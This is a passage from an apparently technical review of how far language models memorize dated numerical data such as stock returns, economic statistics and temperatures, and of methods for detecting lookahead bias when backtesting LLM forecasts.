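These tests do not show how often a figure must appear in training before a model can recall it, because outsiders don't know how often the figures appeared. Kotawala investigated this with a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and 480 randomly generated monthly returns that it could not have seen before. Kotawala dated the returns from 1980 to 2019, set 24 of them aside, and then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a small, specialized dataset. In different versions of the dataset,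 each date and value appeared together 0, 1, 5 or 20 times, with filler text to keep the total length the same. Training went through the dataset eight times, so five mentions meant 40 exposures.

Kotawala tested 30 of the months in the training set. The model reproduced all 30 values exactly after 20 mentions. After five mentions, its answers looked like guesses, and their correlation with the true values averaged 0.035 over four training runs.

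A second test on the same models gave a very different picture. Instead of asking for an answer, Kotawala took five candidate values and calculated how probable the model made each one. For a value v made up of tokens v_1 to v_m, the score was

(1/m) Σ log p(v_i | question, v_1, …, v_{i−1}).

Dividing by m keeps longer numbers from ranking lower just because they contain more tokens. The five candidates were the true value, the same number with the opposite sign, the value for a neighbouring month, a value from another invented series and a random number. A model that has not memorized the data should rank the true value first about 20% of the time.

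| Mentions of each value | True value ranked first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 67% (average of four runs) |
| 20 | 93% |

In the best of the runs with five mentions, the model ranked the true value first among the five candidates for 29 of the 30 months, but gave it as its answer for only 5. To be the model's answer, the true value has to be more probable than every other number the model could write, but to rank first it has to be more probable than only the four other candidates. Suppose that the true return for some month is 4.37. The model might give 4.37 a probability of 3%, each of the other candidates less than 1%, and 2.10, which is not a candidate, 4%. It will answer 2.10, as if it had no memory of the true return. But 3% is a high probability for one value when more than a thousand are plausible, and a model that had never been exposed to the figure would be unlikely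 to give it that much.

When the true value did not come first, the winner was usually the value for a neighbouring month. The model had evidently stored the numbers and was vague about the dates. (Ranking is not always the more sensitive test. After 20 mentions, the model gave the right answer for all 30 months but ranked the true value first for only 28.)

Anthropic's interface does not provide token probabilities, so Kotawala could test the Claude models only through their answers. The scores may therefore understate what the models have memorized, though the experiment can't show by how much.

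Kotawala's fine-tuning experiment is also only indirect evidence about pretraining, a model's initial training on general text. In pretraining data, the market's return for March 2020 might appear in a news story, a spreadsheet and a blog post, in different formats and with slightly different values, among huge amounts of unrelated text. Kotawala's model was much smaller and was trained intensively on one series, with the values in the same question-and-answer format as the test. The experiment shows that exposure to dated numbers can be enough to produce recall, but five mentions on the web may not have the same effect as five in a fine-tuning set. A larger model might need fewer mentions, or it might need many more because of the surrounding text. Kotawala suggests repeating the work with models whose pretraining data is public.

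*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) gives more direct evidence about pretraining, though for facts about scholarly references and not for prices. Recall improved along an S-shaped curve, roughly

recall ≈ S(a + b log N + c log F),

where S is the S-shaped function, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, F is how much of the training data concerns the topic, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. On obscure topics, models mostly made things up. Recall then rose steadily with size and coverage before levelling off. The curve explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models, so a lot depends on other things. Still, it fits what Kotawala found, with larger models doing better and the most quoted index coming out best.

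Individual shares get less coverage than an index. *ExAnte* (2025) reports that a model's recall of Apple's share price was erratic for dates before mid-2020, even though Apple is one of the most discussed companies. Models probably recall much less about the daily prices of the Chinese shares in NumericBench, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Economic statistics

Government statistics should be easier to remember, since thousands of reports quote the same official figure. Kotawala asked Opus and Sonnet for the US unemployment rate in 30 months between 1980 and 2024, and both were within 0.25 points every time. That margin makes for a lenient test, because unemployment usually changes by only about 0.1 points a month, so a model that remembered January's rate could often use it for March and still be close enough. Annual inflation is a harder test because it ranged from about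 −2% to 14%. Opus was again within 0.25 points in all 30 months, and Sonnet was in 93% of the months it answered.

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested an older model over a longer period in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table shows the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives heavy weight to large misses. All figures are in percentage points, and the two growth rates are quarterly changes expressed as annual rates.

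| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

Claude recalled recent unemployment and inflation almost perfectly. Its GDP figures followed booms and recessions but missed many of the swings between quarters, and its industrial production figures were worse. The larger errors for early decades may reflect a shortage of text from before the internet. But the economy was also more volatile then. Crane and colleagues point out that a model giving a smoothed version of history would make larger errors in volatile periods even if it remembered all periods equally well.

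The results may understate how much Claude had memorized. Crane and colleagues told it to reason step by step, an instruction that worsened a later Claude model's recall of market returns in Kotawala's test. They also note that other researchers measured higher recall of economic data, and suggest that the difference came from the choice of model or prompt.

Recall got worse again just before the cutoff. For most of the four series, the error roughly doubled over the final year of training data, although this comparison uses only a few quarters. News reports cover a figure at once, but books and academic papers that discuss it take months or years to appear, so the training data of a model trained in April 2024 contained fewer mentions of late 2023 than if it had been trained later. A published cutoff is therefore a poor guide to the last date for which a model's recall is good. Claude also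 gave figures for quarters up to 2027, after its cutoff, because the prompt required it to always make an estimate.

### Which version of the figure?

Economic figures often have more than one correct value. Statisticians publish a first estimate of GDP growth within weeks of the end of a quarter and revise it as more data comes in, sometimes years later. Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the first estimate and, separately, for the fully revised figure. They then used regression to find the mixture of the two published figures that best predicted each set of answers from 1980 to 2019. With the weights forced to add up to one, the results were

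answer when asked for the revised figure ≈ 0.41 × first estimate + 0.59 × revised figure

answer when asked for the first estimate ≈ 0.66 × first estimate + 0.34 × revised figure.

If the first estimate was 2.0% and the revised figure was 3.0%, the first equation predicts an answer of about 2.6% and the second predicts about 2.3%. Claude only partly distinguished between the two questions. The researchers averaged ten answers for each quarter, so individual answers may not have mixed the two figures. Some may have given the first estimate and others the revised one.

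Claude recalled first estimates for the 2010s more accurately than revised figures, with an error of 0.55 points compared with 1.07. News reports focus on the first estimate and usually ignore later revisions, so this is further evidence that models remember the figures that people repeat. If an evaluator uses today's official data as the answer key, a model that accurately remembers the original headline figure will be marked wrong. Share prices have a similar problem because data providers often restate old prices after a company splits its shares.

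Data from later quarters may also have influenced some of Claude's answers. Crane and colleagues asked for first estimates again and told Claude to ignore all data from after the quarter being estimated. They compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, the difference between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. If Claude had ignored the later data, its errors should have been unrelated to the surprises. They were unrelated in a simple comparison, but a relationship appeared after the researchers controlled for current, past and expected growth. For 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each extra point of surprise growth in the next quarter went with an answer about 0.16 points higher for the current one. Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the effect was not significant over the whole period from 1960.

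Claude's memory of release dates was also good but imprecise. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, the researchers asked it for the latest available data on 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named data that was not yet out. In January 2015, for example, Claude seems to have expected the monthly employment report on the 2nd, its normal release date, but the report came out on the 9th.

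None of these comparisons included a model that definitely could not have seen the answers in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested several such models, which other researchers had trained only on text from before a fixed date. Given only the date, each model had to judge whether US GDP growth in a quarter was above or below 2%. The score was the probability that a model favoured "above" more strongly for a randomly chosen strong quarter than for a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing should score 0.5. A model whose training data ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. It can't have recalled those outcomes, so it must have had biases about dates that happened to match them.

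A fair test of memory therefore has to compare a model with one that lacks the information, rather than with chance. Six of seven modern open models passed that test. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared the same quarter in different years, the modern models scored between 0.70 and 0.82. Within a single year they scored only 0.53 to 0.62, and too few years contained both strong and weak quarters to show whether the models remembered individual quarters. An open model might therefore recall that 2021 was a good year for growth but not which quarter was best. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, so their results don't contradict the much better recall of Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

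### Usual weather and dated weather

Of these series, temperature is the easiest for a model to estimate without remembering it, because the seasons are so predictable. Kotawala asked three models for the average temperature across the contiguous United States in 30 months between 1980 and 2023. Sonnet's answers had a correlation of 0.993 with the official record, and GPT-5.4's had 0.989. These correlations are much weaker evidence of memory than the similarly high ones for market returns.

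Suppose that a model knows only the usual temperature for January, February and so on, and gives the same answer for a month whatever the year. If s is the standard deviation of the seasonal pattern and d is the standard deviation of the departures from it, the correlation will be

r = s / √(s² + d²).

With s = 15°F and d = 2°F, which are roughly realistic for the United States as a whole, r is 0.991 and the average error would be about 1.6°F. Sonnet's average error was 1.58°F and GPT-5.4's was 1.79°F, so both models could have got their scores without remembering any particular month.

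Four of Opus's 30 answers were tiny numbers such as −1.4, which lowered its correlation to 0.45. Kotawala thinks Opus was giving the difference from the long-term average, which the US weather agency also publishes, and describes the four answers as consistent with that record. If they were accurate, they are better evidence of memory of specific dates than the other 26, because a model that knows only that Decembers are cold cannot work out whether December 2013 was colder than usual. On the other 26, Opus's average error was 1.14°F, somewhat smaller than that of the imaginary model with only seasonal knowledge.

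In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models know typical temperatures. They asked models for the average July temperature between 1991 and 2020 at 15,395 land points on a one-degree grid. The prompt gave the coordinates and, where possible, the country, region and nearest city. The correct answers came from ERA5, a global record that combines observations with a weather model.

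GPT-5 had the lowest root-mean-square error of the models tested, at 3.49°C, compared with 3.68°C for GPT-5-mini and 5.24°C for GPT-5-nano. A model that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe as specialized for climate had the highest error, at 10.20°C, so training on climate text does not necessarily teach a model local temperatures.

GPT-5's error was 1.93°C at points below 500 metres, which make up about 60% of the total. Above 4,000 metres it was 11.29°C, mostly because its answers were too warm. The prompt did not mention altitude, and in mountainous areas the nearest city is often in a valley, so GPT-5 may have been giving the city's temperature. When the researchers removed place names and left the coordinates, errors rose by an average of 27% across 13 model configurations, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 3.68°C to 5.57°C. Writers describe the weather in named towns much more often than at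 coordinates.

The models could not recall how the climate had changed in particular places. Kuznetsov and colleagues asked them for the difference in average July temperature between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96°C of warming, close to the true figure of 1.05°C, but its answers for individual places had almost no correlation with the actual changes. It had apparently learned the widely reported global trend but not the local records behind it.

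Even a perfect score on these questions would not show that a model could recall the weather on a particular day. A model may correctly state that July afternoons in a French town are usually about 27°C but be unable to give the temperature there on 14 July 2024. Many questions about the weather on a given date can also be answered without any knowledge of that date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes forecasting questions about whether a French weather station will be warmer on some future date than on the day of the forecast. At Mont-de-Marsan, in the south-west, the temperature on one forecast day was 11.7°C, and anyone who knows the French climate can say that a day in July will almost certainly be warmer. The paper's forecasting method relied on readings from the same calendar date in earlier years, and it did well.

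An evaluator can separate recall of a particular day's temperature from knowledge of the seasons by subtracting the usual value. Let c be the usual temperature for a place and calendar day, x the true reading and a the model's answer. The evaluator then checks whether a − c rises and falls with x − c. A model that always gives the usual temperature has a − c = 0 every day, so it gets no credit for knowing the seasons.

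The weather questions in Li and colleagues' NumericBench concern dated readings. For example, a model may have to find the first date when the temperature reached a given threshold, or the hottest date with humidity below a given level. Without the table, it would need to recall the daily record to be sure of the answer, though climate knowledge could help it rule out some options, such as winter dates for a summer temperature.

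*GHCN-D* (McKinnon, 2016) describes a public database of daily measurements from more than 90,000 weather stations, about two-thirds of which record only precipitation. There appears to be no published test of whether language models can recall these readings. Most of them probably appear in very little text outside the database and its copies, so models are likely to recall them poorly, except for famous days such as a national heat record that many newspapers reported.

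## Can a forecast of a past figure be told apart from a memory of it?

Economists usually judge a forecasting method by backtesting it: they run it on past dates and compare its forecasts with what happened. To backtest a statistical model for 2005, they fit it only to data from before 2005. They can't do this with an ordinary language model, because its developer has trained it on text from every year up to its training cutoff. A backtest of the model is therefore open to lookahead bias, since the training text may include the outcomes it is asked to forecast.

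Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that a backtest on dates covered by a model's training data cannot measure forecasting ability. Let θ be the model the developer trained, and θ_t the model the same training would have produced if the data had stopped at date t. Researchers want θ_t's forecast, but they have only θ. If θ gives the right answer, θ_t might also have reached it by analysis, or θ might have recalled the outcome. If θ gives a wrong answer, θ_t might have made the same mistake, or θ might be imitating what people believed at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any answer from θ is compatible with every possible answer from θ_t.

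The argument still allows some uses of old data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task future-invariant if θ and θ_t would give the same answer. Counting the days in a supplied table of share prices should be future-invariant. Judging whether a 2007 article about housing was optimistic is not, because a model whose training data covered the 2008 crash may classify the article's sentences as warnings. This is lookahead bias even if the article contains nothing from after 2007 and was never in the training data.

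This matters because models can remember many outcomes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which had a cutoff of October 2023, for US economic figures from 1990 onwards. Its average error was 0.03 percentage points for monthly unemployment and 0.15 for the first estimate of quarterly GDP growth. A model that remembered only a neighbouring month's unemployment rate would have made larger errors. After the cutoff, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95. For jobs figures, the average error rose from 0.00% in the last ten years before the cutoff to 97.4% after it.

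### Instructions and masks

Many researchers try to prevent lookahead bias by telling the model to ignore everything after a given date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore information from after 2010 and to forecast whether GDP growth in a quarter would exceed 2.5%. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of quarters from then until its training cutoff, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after the training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

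That 40% is probably two quarters out of five, since the data ended in February 2025. Five quarters are enough here only because the gap is so wide. A model with a true accuracy of 98% would get three or more of five quarters wrong less than once in 10,000 tries. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. The monthly series had 17 months after the cutoff, and random guessing on 17 yes-or-no questions usually scores between 29% and 71%. For this reason, Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to the common practice of adding a short test on newer data to a long backtest as a "robustness check". A similar score on the newer data may only mean that the sample was too small to show a difference.

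Even if the instruction had lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, the drop would not have shown that the model was forecasting without using its memory of the outcome, because a model can imitate a less informed forecaster while its parameters still encode the outcome. Training a model further to make it "forget" has the same problem. Unless researchers can examine the parameters, they can't tell whether the model has lost the information or has learned not to output it.

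Masking means removing names, dates and other identifying details from the prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening statement of a company's earnings call and replaced its names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified the company as Ethan Allen, an American furniture maker, and the call as the first quarter of 2018. Phrases left in the text, such as "design centers" and "change in the tax laws", probably revealed both. GPT-4o identified the company in every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time. Removing the date from a day's front-page headlines in *The Wall Street Journal* didn't hide it either.

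A model that can name the masked company may also remember what its shares did next, though naming the company doesn't prove that it does. Even a model that can't name the company may recognise the industry or the state of the economy, so memory could still affect its forecast. Masking can also remove information that a good forecaster needs. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, cite work in which this loss did more damage than the lookahead bias that masking was meant to prevent. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which masked headlines gave better forecasts than the originals even within the training period, apparently because the model's general impressions of a company had been distracting it. Price tables are especially hard to mask, because the figures that could identify the share are the ones that the model needs.

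Researchers may have the same problem if they never ask a model for a forecast but feed its embeddings into their own forecasting equation. Lopez-Lira and colleagues embedded unfinished sentences such as "In Q4 2020, the earliest estimate of the US GDP growth rate was". These embeddings helped to predict inflation and unemployment, although the sentences contained no economic data. This is weaker evidence than direct recall, because both series change slowly and an embedding that captured only the date might also have helped.

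### Changing the date

The proof by Lopez-Lira and colleagues holds only "without further assumptions", so a test that adds a reasonable assumption may still be informative. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) assume that a model following its instructions should give the same forecast when only irrelevant details of the prompt change.

One of their prompts sets the date as 15 May 2005, gives the Federal Reserve's interest rate as 3.0%, US economic growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%, and asks for the interest rate on 15 May 2006. It rules out any knowledge from after 15 May 2002 apart from those statistics. Kimi-K2 Instruct, an open Chinese model, correctly answered 5.0%. It explained that the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s pointed to a quarter-point rise at each of the next eight meetings, which is what happened. The explanation is sensible and refers only to the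 permitted period, but a model could produce the same one after recalling the answer.

Eliseev and Seleznev therefore compare forecasts from prompts with real and fake dates. The table shows how the two tests would work for this prompt, with 2045 as an example of a fake year.

| Prompt | "Today" | Knowledge allowed up to | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test I, real date | May 2005 | May 2002 | 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.5% |
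| Test I, fake date | May 2045 | May 2002 | The same |
| Test II, real date | May 2005 | May 2005 | The same |
| Test II, fake date | May 2045 | May 2005 | The same |

A model's answers vary between attempts, so the researchers collect many forecasts for each prompt and compare the two distributions. In test I, a model that follows the prompt would use the same statistics and permitted knowledge for both dates. If the forecasts differ, the stated date has influenced them, probably because the model has stored information about 2006 and none about 2046.

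Test II looks for a different problem, which Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. Even a model with no knowledge of 2006 may have trained on the speeches, news reports and policy debates of early 2005. It will lack such detailed background when it makes real forecasts after its release, so the backtest will overstate its accuracy. In test II, the model may use this background for the real date, but for the fake date the background is forty years old. If the model passed test I, a difference in test II points to context bias. If it failed test I, the difference could come from context bias, lookahead bias or both.

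None of the models that Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed either test. This is good evidence that the date affected the models' answers, but it doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from memory. Some of the difference may arise because a forecaster whose knowledge ended in 2002 could reasonably be less sure about the Federal Reserve's habits in 2045 than in 2005.

Passing would prove even less, and Eliseev and Seleznev warn that it guarantees nothing. A model could recognise spring 2005 from the three statistics, whatever year the prompt states, and recall the 5.0% both times. Its two sets of forecasts would then match perfectly even though both came from memory.

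Fake date tests do have one advantage over the check that Crane and colleagues used to see whether later data had influenced Claude's GDP figures. That check works only if professional forecasters used all the information available to them, which the tests don't assume.

### Asking for the outcome with only a name and a date

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, estimated how much a model had memorized about each outcome, then checked whether its forecasts were more accurate where that estimate was higher.

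Gao and colleagues use Kodak as their main example. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020. They asked whether the closing price went up or down, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recall. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

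They define a model's lookahead propensity, or LAP, as

LAP = P(up) + P(down),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. It is near 1 when the model commits itself to a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown". LAP doesn't depend on whether the direction is right.

In a separate prompt, the model saw the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients" and judged it "good" for the share price. Someone who knew nothing about the next day might well have said the same, so this one forecast does not reveal whether memory played any part. Gao and colleagues needed many forecasts to find out. They took 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, scored the model's judgement of each as +1 (good), 0 (neutral) or −1 (bad), and fitted the equation

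next-day return = φ × signal + η × LAP + δ × (signal × LAP) + company and date effects.

The signal is the model's judgement of the headline. The company and date effects account for the average return of each company and each day. The key coefficient, δ, measures how much the return associated with a one-step change in the signal increases when LAP rises from 0 to 1. If memory leaks into the forecasts, the signal should be more accurate where the model remembers more, and δ should be positive.

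Gao and colleagues estimated φ at 0.141 and δ at 0.162. When the model showed no recall, next-day returns were therefore 0.14 percentage points higher on average after a good headline than after a neutral one. When the model was certain of a direction, the difference was 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.30 points. The t-statistic for δ (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 3.64, well above the usual significance threshold of about 2.

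In the same test with earnings calls, the model had to predict a company's capital expenditure (spending on buildings, equipment and the like) two quarters later. The corresponding t-statistic was 2.01, so the evidence was much weaker. Average LAP was only 0.03, compared with 0.41 for share prices. Far fewer people write about changes in a company's quarterly capital expenditure than about its share price.

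In 2024, just after Llama's cutoff, LAP was below 0.0001 for every share-price query, and δ was no longer significant. The drop in LAP shows that the model responds very differently to dates before and after its cutoff. Gao and colleagues see it as strong evidence that LAP measures memory, but a model could also have learned to answer "unknown" about recent dates, whatever it had stored about earlier ones.

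High LAP also doesn't reliably indicate correct recall. When Gao and colleagues used P(up) − P(down) alone to predict returns, a rise of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a return only 0.127 points higher, about 3% of a standard deviation of returns. The Kodak case is therefore exceptional, and the model usually favored a direction without reliably recalling the correct one. The same model gave a figure in all 60 cases when Kotawala asked it about invented financial series, though that prompt didn't offer "unknown" as an answer.

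The proof that δ reveals leakage also assumes that surprises in returns are typically the same size at high and low LAP. But average LAP peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, an extremely volatile year, and newspapers write more about dramatic price moves than about small ones. The signal has only three values, so a "good" headline in a turbulent week may precede a much larger rise than one in a quiet week. That could make δ positive without any leakage.

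The 2024 results should help to rule this out, but they are a weak check because LAP barely varied that year. More troublingly, the tiny differences that remained between P(up) and P(down) after the cutoff, typically less than one in a million, still predicted companies' capital expenditure, with a t-statistic of 2.98. These differences can't be memories, because the quarters came after the cutoff. The main analysis controlled for each company separately, but there were too few quarters to do that here, so the differences may reflect which companies usually invest heavily.

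Memory also cannot explain most of the model's ability to predict returns from headlines. Without the LAP terms, a one-step change in the signal was associated with a return 0.21 points higher in 2012–2023 and 0.44 points higher in 2024, when the model could not have known the outcomes. The 2024 result shows that the model could extract useful information from a headline without having seen what happened next. The comparison does not rule out lookahead bias in the earlier results, because the two periods differ in other ways.

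Gao and colleagues' test applies to a whole collection of forecasts, while Roy and colleagues tried to identify the individual forecasts that came from memory, so that investors could discard them. They used membership-inference scores, which are calculated from a model's token probabilities and intended to be higher for text in its training data. They checked whether the scores could identify which of seven models with different cutoffs had trained on data from a given date. In 99% of comparisons, the best raw scores were higher for a model that had trained on data from that date than for one that had not. But some models produced higher scores than others on any text. When Roy and colleagues measured each score relative to the same model's usual scores, the figure fell to between 49% and 54%, where 50% is chance.

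Filtering out forecasts on this basis did not improve investment returns after allowing for risk and trading costs. Dropping the weakest of the seven models worked better than any of the filters. In the first version of the paper, Roy and colleagues reported a 49% improvement, but they withdrew that claim after finding errors in their backtest, such as charging trading costs to the comparison strategies but not to their own.

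### Subtracting what the model recalls

Another approach is to remove the model's own recalled figures from its forecasts. If the forecasts depend on memory, what remains should no longer match the truth. Kotawala tried this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 a month and asking how investors had felt about US shares, on a scale from −1 to +1. The prompt included no data and did not request a return.

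Sonnet's sentiment scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the market's actual returns over 77 months. Kotawala had asked Sonnet to recall the return for each of these months. Kotawala then fitted a straight line to predict the sentiment score from the recalled return and kept only the part of the score that the line could not explain. This remainder had a correlation of 0.02 with actual returns. For Opus, which was tested on 40 months, the same procedure reduced the correlation from 0.64 to 0.02.

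Kotawala summarises the drop as

LeakShare = 1 − (correlation of the remainder)² / (original correlation)²,

which is 99.9% for both models. *Recall Residualisation* applies the method more widely, to five language models on four public benchmarks of numerical series. The original correlations were as high as 0.93 in size, and none of the remainders exceeded 0.17. LeakShare was at least 97% in 19 of the 20 combinations.

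These results do not prove that the signals came from memory, because the method would give nearly the same result for a forecaster who used no memory if the model's recall was good enough.

Let T be the true return, S the signal and R the recalled return, all scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that the signal comes from skill alone and has a correlation ρ with the truth, while recall has a correlation r with the truth. Then

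S = ρT + e and R = rT + f,

where e and f are errors that are independent of T and of each other. S and R are both related to T, so they have a correlation of ρr with each other even though neither influenced the other. The best straight-line prediction of S from R is ρrR, which leaves the remainder

u = S − ρrR.

The covariance of u with T is ρ − ρr × r = ρ(1 − r²), and the variance of u is 1 − ρ²r². The correlation between the remainder and the truth is therefore

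ρ(1 − r²) / √(1 − ρ²r²).

If r is close to 1, the recalled figures are almost the same as the true ones. Subtracting them removes nearly everything a good forecast has in common with the truth, so the numerator is close to 0 however skilled the forecaster is. The table shows the result for a signal with Sonnet's correlation of 0.74, assuming the correlation comes entirely from skill.

| Correlation of recall with the truth (r) | Correlation of the remainder with the truth | LeakShare |
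|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 94% |
| 0.97 | 0.06 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 99.9% |

None of these rows contains leakage, yet LeakShare is close to 100% when recall is nearly perfect. Even a perfect forecast (ρ = 1) would leave a correlation of only √(1 − r²), or 0.20 when r is 0.98.

Sonnet's recalled returns had a correlation of 0.98 with actual returns over the 77 months. Given that, pure skill would leave a correlation of about 0.04 and pure memory would leave 0. Kotawala measured 0.02, which is halfway, and the sampling error is also about 0.02. For Opus, pure skill would leave about 0.02, which is what Kotawala found. The drop in correlation therefore can't distinguish skill from memory for either model.

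Kotawala recognises a closely related limit in the paper's worst-case ceiling on how much of a signal's success could come from memory, which "neither establishes nor excludes a strong leak". The ceiling can be high even where memory is unlikely to have helped. In one of Kotawala's examples, a 2023 study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT-4 judged news headlines, the ceiling is 100% of the reported profit. But as Gao and colleagues point out, that study tested GPT-4 on news from after its cutoff, so the model should have had no outcomes to remember.

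Kotawala treats the fall from 0.74 to 0.02 as an actual estimate of the leak for this one prompt. The derivation shows that this estimate has the same weakness as the ceiling. When recall is nearly perfect, memory could account for all of the signal or none of it, even with a LeakShare of 99.9%.

How much this weakens the 20-combination study depends on how well each model recalled each series. A LeakShare of 97% would be strong evidence of leakage if the recalled figures were only weakly correlated with the true ones. But for a signal with a correlation of 0.74, skill alone would produce that LeakShare whenever the correlation between recalled and true figures was above about 0.94.

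Another result in *Recall Residualisation* is more persuasive. The study gave the earlier values of each series to time-series foundation models, which are models pretrained on many numerical series to forecast new ones. For the same months, they did about as well as a simple equation that predicts each value from the previous one. If specialised forecasters with the full price history can barely beat that equation, it is hard to believe that a language model given only a date and a label reached a correlation anywhere near 0.93 through skill.

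The sentiment scores can't have come from forecasting skill either, because Kotawala's question was closed-book. It is unclear whether Sonnet used the recalled return or more general knowledge of the period.

The model's mistakes are more useful than its successes for telling a forecast from a memory. If Sonnet recalls a fall in a month when the market rose, and its sentiment score is also negative, the score probably came from the mistaken figure. Sonnet made too few large mistakes about recent decades for this test to work well, but Kotawala also tested 30 months from 1926 to 1965, for which the correlation between recalled and actual returns was only 0.31.

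If the sentiment scores had come from the recalled returns, they should have followed those returns even when the recall was wrong. The score rose by 0.064 for each percentage point of recalled return in the later period, but by only 0.012 in the older one. For each percentage point of actual return, it rose by similar amounts in both periods, 0.066 in the later and 0.061 in the older. Thirty months is a small sample, and Opus showed a smaller difference. Still, the result suggests that Sonnet relied partly on knowledge of events such as the Great Depression and the Second World War, which is also Kotawala's interpretation.

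The method has the opposite weakness when a model recalls the figures badly but knows the history well, because subtracting the recalled figures leaves most of the historical knowledge in place. An evaluator could then mistake that knowledge for forecasting skill.

### Models trained up to a given year

The most direct solution is to build θ_t, the model whose training data excludes the outcome. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve models trained from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text that a crawler had collected by the cutoff year. The collection date is safer than the date printed on a page, because site owners can edit old pages.

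Developers normally also train a model to follow instructions, often with answers written by people or newer models. Those answers could introduce later knowledge. Yan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write questions and answers from each year's documents. A program then rejected any answer containing a word that was neither in the source document nor on a short list of connecting words, such as pronouns and conjunctions.

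They checked the cutoffs with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For the 2020 model, relative perplexity on company news headlines began to rise around 2020 and kept rising, as expected if the model had not been trained on later news.

The series allows a comparison that is impossible with most language models. Yan and colleagues took 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 and had the previous year's model, whose training data predated the outcomes, judge each year's headlines. They then had the 2024 model judge them all. For the previous-year models, a rise of one standard deviation in the signal went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher. For the 2024 model, the return was 33.0 basis points higher. Access to later data went with an improvement of 4.7 basis points, or about 17%.

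Yan and colleagues emphasise a much larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. They split the 2024 model's signal into the clean model's signal and the difference between the two, then estimated how well each part predicted returns. The premium is the extra return associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the difference. Its t-statistic was 10.65, so the 2024 model clearly added information that the clean models lacked.

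But that information need not have been about the future. Suppose two equally good analysts read the same headlines without knowing what happened next, and each makes some random mistakes. The average of their judgements will usually be more accurate than either judgement alone, so the difference between the second analyst's judgement and the first's will help to predict returns. Two clean models could produce a positive premium in the same way. To find out how much of the 26.4 basis points comes from lookahead bias, researchers could train two models with the same cutoff but different random starting points and measure the premium between them.

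The 17% improvement is a better estimate of the inflation, but some of it may have come from the 2024 model being better at interpreting headlines. That model averaged 41.8% on general language tests, compared with 39.4% for the 2013 model. Yan and colleagues think data quality is an unlikely explanation, partly because another series of dated models, PIT, performed steadily from year to year after 2014. PIT's 4-billion-parameter base models showed a smaller improvement of about 10%, from 29.6 to 32.7 basis points.

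Other evidence also suggests that lookahead bias is modest when the model has a headline to work from. Roy and colleagues describe a study by Songrun He and colleagues, which compared dated models with a much larger conventional model and found similar returns after adjusting for risk. In Yan and colleagues' own tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model more than twice the size of theirs, reached 29.5 basis points, barely more than the clean models' 28.3. These results don't apply to prompts that give a model only a date, because the model then has only its stored knowledge to draw on.

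The DatedGPT models have a clean cutoff but are much weaker than Llama-3.3-70B, which has more than fifty times as many parameters as each of them. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, they score about 25%, the same as random guessing, and other models of their size do no better. Each pretraining run took about 2,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, and pretraining a leading model once for every year would take vastly more.

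Small models also can't stand in for large ones. If a clean 1.3-billion-parameter model fails to forecast a series and a leading model succeeds, the leading model may have remembered the outcome or may be better at forecasting. The comparison works only if the two models are identical except for their data. The DatedGPT models can't yet be used for this comparison on long tables, because Yan and colleagues trained them on sequences of 2,048 tokens, while NumericBench's stock prompts average about 27,500.

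## Can items generated by simple rules leak?

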